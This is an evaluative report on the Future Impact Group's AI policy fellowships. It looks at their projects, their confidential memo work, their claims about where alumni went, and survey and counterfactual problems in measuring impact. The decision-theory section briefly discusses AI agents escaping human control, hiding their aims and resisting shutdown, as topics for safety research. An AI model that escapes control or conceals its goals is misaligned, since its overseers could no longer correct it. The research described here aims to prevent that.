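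Two of Hammond's projects resemble later publications. For the project on cooperative intelligence, Hammond already had a definition and wanted a fellow to connect it with earlier ones from game theory, psychology and other fields. It was modelled on Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) extends Legg and Hutter's definition to include dealing with a wide range of other agents. It measures whether an agent finds opportunities for mutual gain in settings where it can do well only by taking them. This is close to the idea in the advert, but the resemblance doesn't make the paper a FIG output. The paper is mainly about testing agents, whereas Hammond planned one about the definition itself.

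The algorithmic trading project has a looser match. Trading programs already compete at high speed, and Hammond wanted to learn from how regulators prevent collusion and sudden crashes. A memo announced in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* recommends continuous monitoring and automatic containment of AI agents, which sounds rather like stock exchanges' automatic trading halts. But the memo followed a workshop of experts, and finance was only one of several fields it drew on. A fellow's research may have contributed to it, although the overlap in subject is weak evidence of that.

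### Decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Elliott Thornley, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, offered fellows a choice of projects on using it to design AI systems that stay under human control. One topic was whether training agents to be impatient would help. If an agent halves the value of a reward for every day it has to wait, 100 points in ten days are worth about 0.1 points today. Such an agent would have little to gain from a long plan to escape control, though it might still do harm for a quick reward. Other topics included how to detect agents that hide their aims and whether it is ethical to train agents to allow shutdown.

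According to FIG, Thornley expected a blog post first and perhaps a joint paper later. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, by Thornley and others, covers a related subject but dates from 2024, so it can't have come from the spring 2025 round. Thornley attended FIG's residency in spring 2024, so the paper may be linked to an earlier round, but this is unconfirmed.

A second project, led by Chi Nguyen, Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper, aimed to make AI systems better at reasoning about decision theory. They considered building a set of critiques of philosophical arguments, most of them deliberately flawed, and labelling each as good or bad. They would then train a model to tell good critiques from bad ones, and might later use it to train another model to write critiques. Introducing the flaws deliberately is a sensible way to get reliable labels in a subject where experts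 often disagree.

The leads warned applicants that they might publish only part of the work. A test becomes less useful once its questions are public, because models may learn the answers in training. The leads also thought the research might improve AI capabilities in general, not just in philosophy. So there might be little published work to find even if the project went well.

### Work for private readers

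Other fellows signed up for work that was unlikely to be published. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind wanted several fellows to write policy memos of two to four pages, usually within two to seven days, on subjects such as government procurement rules or the safety policies of rival companies. In its advert, FIG told applicants to expect about two memos a week, for which Google DeepMind would pay them. The advert doesn't call the memos confidential, but they were meant to answer Krier's questions, so there was no particular reason to publish them.

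The memos for Longview Philanthropy were explicitly confidential, so fellows could list the work on their CVs but couldn't show it to anyone. Suryansh Mehta, who worked at both Longview and FIG, wanted fellows to turn grantmakers' analyses into one- or two-page summaries for wealthy donors, and to help with policy updates and reports on grantees. Much of this was writing and editing rather than original research. The pay was £30 to £50 an hour.

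The Future Impact Group's 2024 call for applicants mentions confidential memos for meetings with cloud computing providers, but doesn't give their number, their subjects or the people who attended the meetings. The group would know whether the memos existed, but it was also trying to attract applicants.

Counting publications is a poor way to compare fellows because some of their work is private. Someone who wrote 24 useful memos for Google DeepMind would score zero, below someone who made a small contribution to one paper. Estimating the private work wouldn't fix the problem, because the adverts show only what the leads wanted, and a failed project would look the same from public information as a confidential success.

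Of the 15 policy projects that FIG advertised for spring 2025, two were for private memos and two were mainly for organising expert meetings, on open-source AI and on international security. Dividing the number of known papers by 15 to get a success rate would count all four as failures, even if the fellows did exactly what the project leads asked.

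## Where alumni went and what FIG says about its impact

In its 2024 call for applicants, the Future Impact Group wrote that alumni had "received offers" from organisations such as OpenAI, GovAI and "the UK's AI Policy Team". Searches found no other public claim by FIG about where its alumni went.

FIG gives no names or numbers. It doesn't say how many people had completed a fellowship by then, or whether anyone accepted an offer. The sentence would be true if just two alumni had received three offers between them. Those two would be 10% of the alumni if 20 people had finished, or 2% if 100 had. FIG also doesn't say in the call what the offers were for. GovAI runs short fellowships of its own, so its offer may have been for another temporary place.

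The government body is also unclear, because "AI Policy Team" reads more like a description than an official name. FIG may have meant civil servants working on AI policy in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) was part of the same department, but it mainly tested AI systems, so "policy team" would be an odd name for it.

The claim is probably true, because AI policy is a small field and a false claim could easily embarrass FIG. It is decent evidence that some alumni did well, but it doesn't show how common this was. Applications closed on 28 September 2024, when FIG was little more than a year old, so anyone with an offer by then had probably been close to employable before the fellowship.

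### The few careers on record

Searches of staff pages, author affiliations and public posts found only one person with a stated FIG fellowship and a later job. Thomas van Damme joined the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, in October 2025 to work on AI scenarios. The centre's *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* (2025) mentions research experience from "his FIG Fellowship" and the University of Antwerp, but not his FIG project or its dates.

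That post was itself a fellowship. The Talos Network, which helps people start careers in European AI policy, pays for placements of four to six months at organisations like this one. Such a placement is a real step into the field, but the host takes less of a risk than an ordinary employer because it doesn't pay the salary.

| Fellow | FIG project | Later post found |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas van Damme | Not stated | Talos Fellow at the Centre for Future Generations, October 2025 |
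| Luhan Mikaelson | Preferences in language models (paper published November 2025) | None |
| Fırat Akova | Research ethics for digital minds (under way in early 2026) | None |

Both projects are recent, so the two blanks aren't surprising. Searches found nobody who publicly linked a FIG fellowship to a later government job or a place on a graduate programme.

Matthew Sharp, first author of *Agentic Inequality*, would be a more impressive case, but it is unconfirmed that he was a FIG fellow. He may also have joined the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative before the FIG project began. Both the October 2025 and August 2026 versions of the paper place him there, and the October version also lists him at the consultancy Access Partnership. The Initiative's page, *Matthew Sharp*, describes him as a research affiliate alongside his consultancy job and gives no starting date. Neither employer's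 page mentions FIG, although Access Partnership's *Dr Matthew Sharp* mentions a GovAI Winter Fellowship.

His career also shows why it can be hard to attribute alumni's later jobs to FIG. Before Access Partnership, he had worked for the World Bank, the University of Oxford and McKinsey, and he has a PhD from the London School of Economics. An older Access Partnership staff page, *Matthew Sharp*, lists him as a senior manager, and he is now an associate director. Even if he was a fellow, it would make little sense to credit FIG with the promotion, because his career was already well under way.

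The public record surely misses some alumni. People often leave short part-time fellowships off their staff pages, and search engines index professional networking sites poorly. Some project leads may also hire their fellows directly. Future Impact Group's *AI Policy* (2025) offered "potential for full-time roles" to fellows who wrote Longview Philanthropy's confidential donor memos. Someone hired that way might appear on Longview's website without any mention of FIG.

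### No public evaluation

Searches in late 2026 found no evaluation of FIG, no survey of its alumni and no assessment by a funder, though FIG may have surveyed its alumni privately and its funders may have unpublished assessments. On its programme page, FIG promises fellows "valuable research experience" and "lasting professional networks", but gives no figures on how often they get them.

Funders' decisions are some evidence of confidence in FIG. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to FIG, and Longview enlisted FIG to help review applications for Longview's fellowships. A grant shows that a funder expected good results, but it doesn't show that anyone measured them afterwards. Longview's choice isn't fully independent, because FIG co-founder Suryansh Mehta has worked there.

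Other programmes have published more about their fellows. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, has a page that lists its 2024 fellows by name, with their projects and, for at least some, what they did next. One, for instance, had accepted a position at GovAI. FIG could publish a similar page with its alumni's permission, which would answer most of the questions about the 2024 claim.

Such pages favour people with good news, and even a complete one wouldn't measure impact. ERA, which ran an eight-week summer fellowship for junior researchers, published alumni profiles in 2023 and warned that they were "not intended to provide proof of the impact". An evaluation needs figures for everyone who took part, including people who left the field.

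### Who answers a survey

FIG could ask its alumni what MATS, the larger mentorship programme, asked its own, though the answers would leave much open. MATS (2024) surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in early to mid 2024, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (roughly, getting AI systems to do what people intend, or limiting the damage if they don't). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%.

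If the 72 people who replied are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 didn't reply. The 78% is 56 of the 72 who replied. The share among all alumni depends on what the other 85 or so were doing.

| Assumption about the 85 who didn't reply | Alumni in alignment work | Share of all 157 |
|---|---|---|
| None did alignment work | 56 | 36% |
| They were half as likely to as those who replied | 89 | 57% |
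| They were just as likely to | 122 | 78% |
| All did | 141 | 90% |

The extremes are unlikely, but the survey alone can't rule them out. They are 54 percentage points apart because 54% of alumni didn't reply. If FIG found out what 90% of its alumni were doing, the extremes would be ten points apart, whatever the answers were. FIG is small enough for its staff to write to all alumni and look up the public profiles of those who don't answer.

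People who have left a field have less reason to answer questions about it, so the true share is more likely below 78% than above it. MATS (2026) similarly warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond to its later survey, which had 123 replies, and that readers should treat the results as an upper bound.

Late replies to the 2024 survey show how this can happen. Only one of the 72 people counted reported working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. Two more alumni who worked on capabilities replied in September, too late to be included. MATS disclosed this in a correction and noted that several other alumni had also replied late, so adding only those two would overstate the share working on capabilities.

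A FIG survey should ask about pay and hours as well as the subject of the work, because independent research may be a funded project that someone chose over a job or something a person does while looking for one. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions "for years". The survey should also separate safety work at AI companies from other work there, because people in AI safety disagree about whether a job at a company such as OpenAI does more good than harm.

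MATS also distinguished stages of hiring that FIG's 2024 claim doesn't separate. Of those who replied, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round, and 64% of those who shared details had accepted an offer. These percentages imply that at most about 25 people, or 16% of all alumni, were known to have accepted an offer. That is far below 78%, partly because many alumni were studying or doing independent research. "Alumni have received offers" would be true of this group, but so would much more favorable and much less favorable summaries.

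### What fellows would have done anyway

Even complete career data would overstate FIG's impact, because FIG selects people who already have good prospects, many of whom would find good jobs in AI policy without a fellowship. In its spring 2025 policy adverts, FIG sought postgraduates, people with machine learning experience, specialists in decision theory and game theory, and generalists with a record of good writing. The ideal candidate for the project on how the US executive branch should respond to AGI had significant experience with that branch.

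Other programmes can be much more selective. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. FIG doesn't appear to have published an equivalent figure.

The number of a programme's alumni who work in a field can be much larger than the number who work there because of the programme. Of the people who took one online course on AI alignment in 2022, 123 were later working roughly full-time on AI safety, including 18 who had been doing so before the course. The organisers estimated that only 20 would not have been in the field without it, although they thought they had helped the other 85 find good opportunities.

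Those estimates rely partly on self-reports, which are difficult evidence to use. In the 2024 survey by MATS, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and few people can say with much confidence what they would have written otherwise. The answers are still useful, and some were specific enough to check, such as the claim that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without MATS. MATS also asked about harm, and one person replied that the programme had slowed their involvement in the field.

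It helps to ask participants what specifically they would have done otherwise. For its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS (2024) reported that 24% of participants might have done alignment research on their own without a mentor, and 21% might have worked at a technology company outside alignment (participants could give more than one answer). For the first group, who might have worked in the field anyway, the programme's impact depends on whether it improved their work. FIG could ask the same question on its application form.

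Many people also do more than one fellowship. Public profiles of 647 people from nine AI safety fellowships, including those run by MATS, GovAI and Talos but not FIG's, show that 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other. Eighty had done one before and 72 did one afterwards. If van Damme finds a permanent job in AI policy, both FIG and Talos can truthfully list him as a success, and anyone adding up their results would count him twice. FIG may have helped him get the Talos place, or he may have been strong enough to get it anyway.

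Comparing fellows with people FIG almost accepted would deal with much of this. FIG and the project leads interview candidates, so they may well know who came second for each place. Runners-up are similar to fellows in ability and interest in the subject, and can still join another programme or get a job, so their careers give a good idea of what would have happened to the fellows without FIG.

Suppose that two years later, 60% of fellows and 45% of runners-up were working on AI policy or safety. FIG's estimated effect would be the difference, about 15 percentage points. But with 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) would run from about −4 to 34 points, so FIG might have had no effect. With 200 in each group, it would run from about 5 to 25. FIG would probably have to combine several rounds to get a useful estimate.

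The runners-up wouldn't be a perfect match, because leads presumably prefer their first choice for reasons that also predict success. Choosing at random between candidates the interviewers rated equally would solve this, though some leads might object. Rejected applicants also have little reason to fill in a survey, so it would be better to look up both groups' public profiles and publish only the totals.

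### The case for part-time, remote places

FIG has a good argument that its counterfactual impact could be larger than its modest format suggests. It observes in its vision statement that most jobs on the problems it cares about are full-time, in person and in a handful of cities. Someone with young children, a job they can't afford to leave or little chance of a visa can do eight hours of research a week at home, but can't spend a summer in Berkeley or London. If that person would otherwise get no research experience, FIG would deserve more credit for their later job in AI policy than it would if they had turned down a rival fellowship.

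Full-time programmes also have drawbacks that a part-time one can avoid. One alumnus told MATS that taking time away had slightly affected their relationship with their PhD supervisor. Another thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their job. A FIG fellow can usually keep their job or doctorate while finding out whether AI policy suits them. For some fellows, the best outcome may be deciding not to change careers, which would count as a failure in most surveys.

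But working online for a few hours a week probably gives fellows less of what people value in a fellowship. In the MATS survey, 82% of respondents said their peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. One respondent was grateful for two months with nothing to think about except work. FIG's fellows may make some similar contacts through its coworking sessions and events, but they spend far less time together.

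The format also suits some projects better than others. For its Google DeepMind memos, the Future Impact Group (FIG) wanted people who could ideally respond to urgent requests during GMT business hours, which is hard for anyone with another job. A project on how to organise AI safety research had no hard requirements and gave fellows 12 weeks to write a blog post. FIG could test its argument simply by asking applicants whether they could accept a full-time place elsewhere. If most of those it selected could, its claim to reach excluded people would be much weaker, however good the fellows' later careers were.
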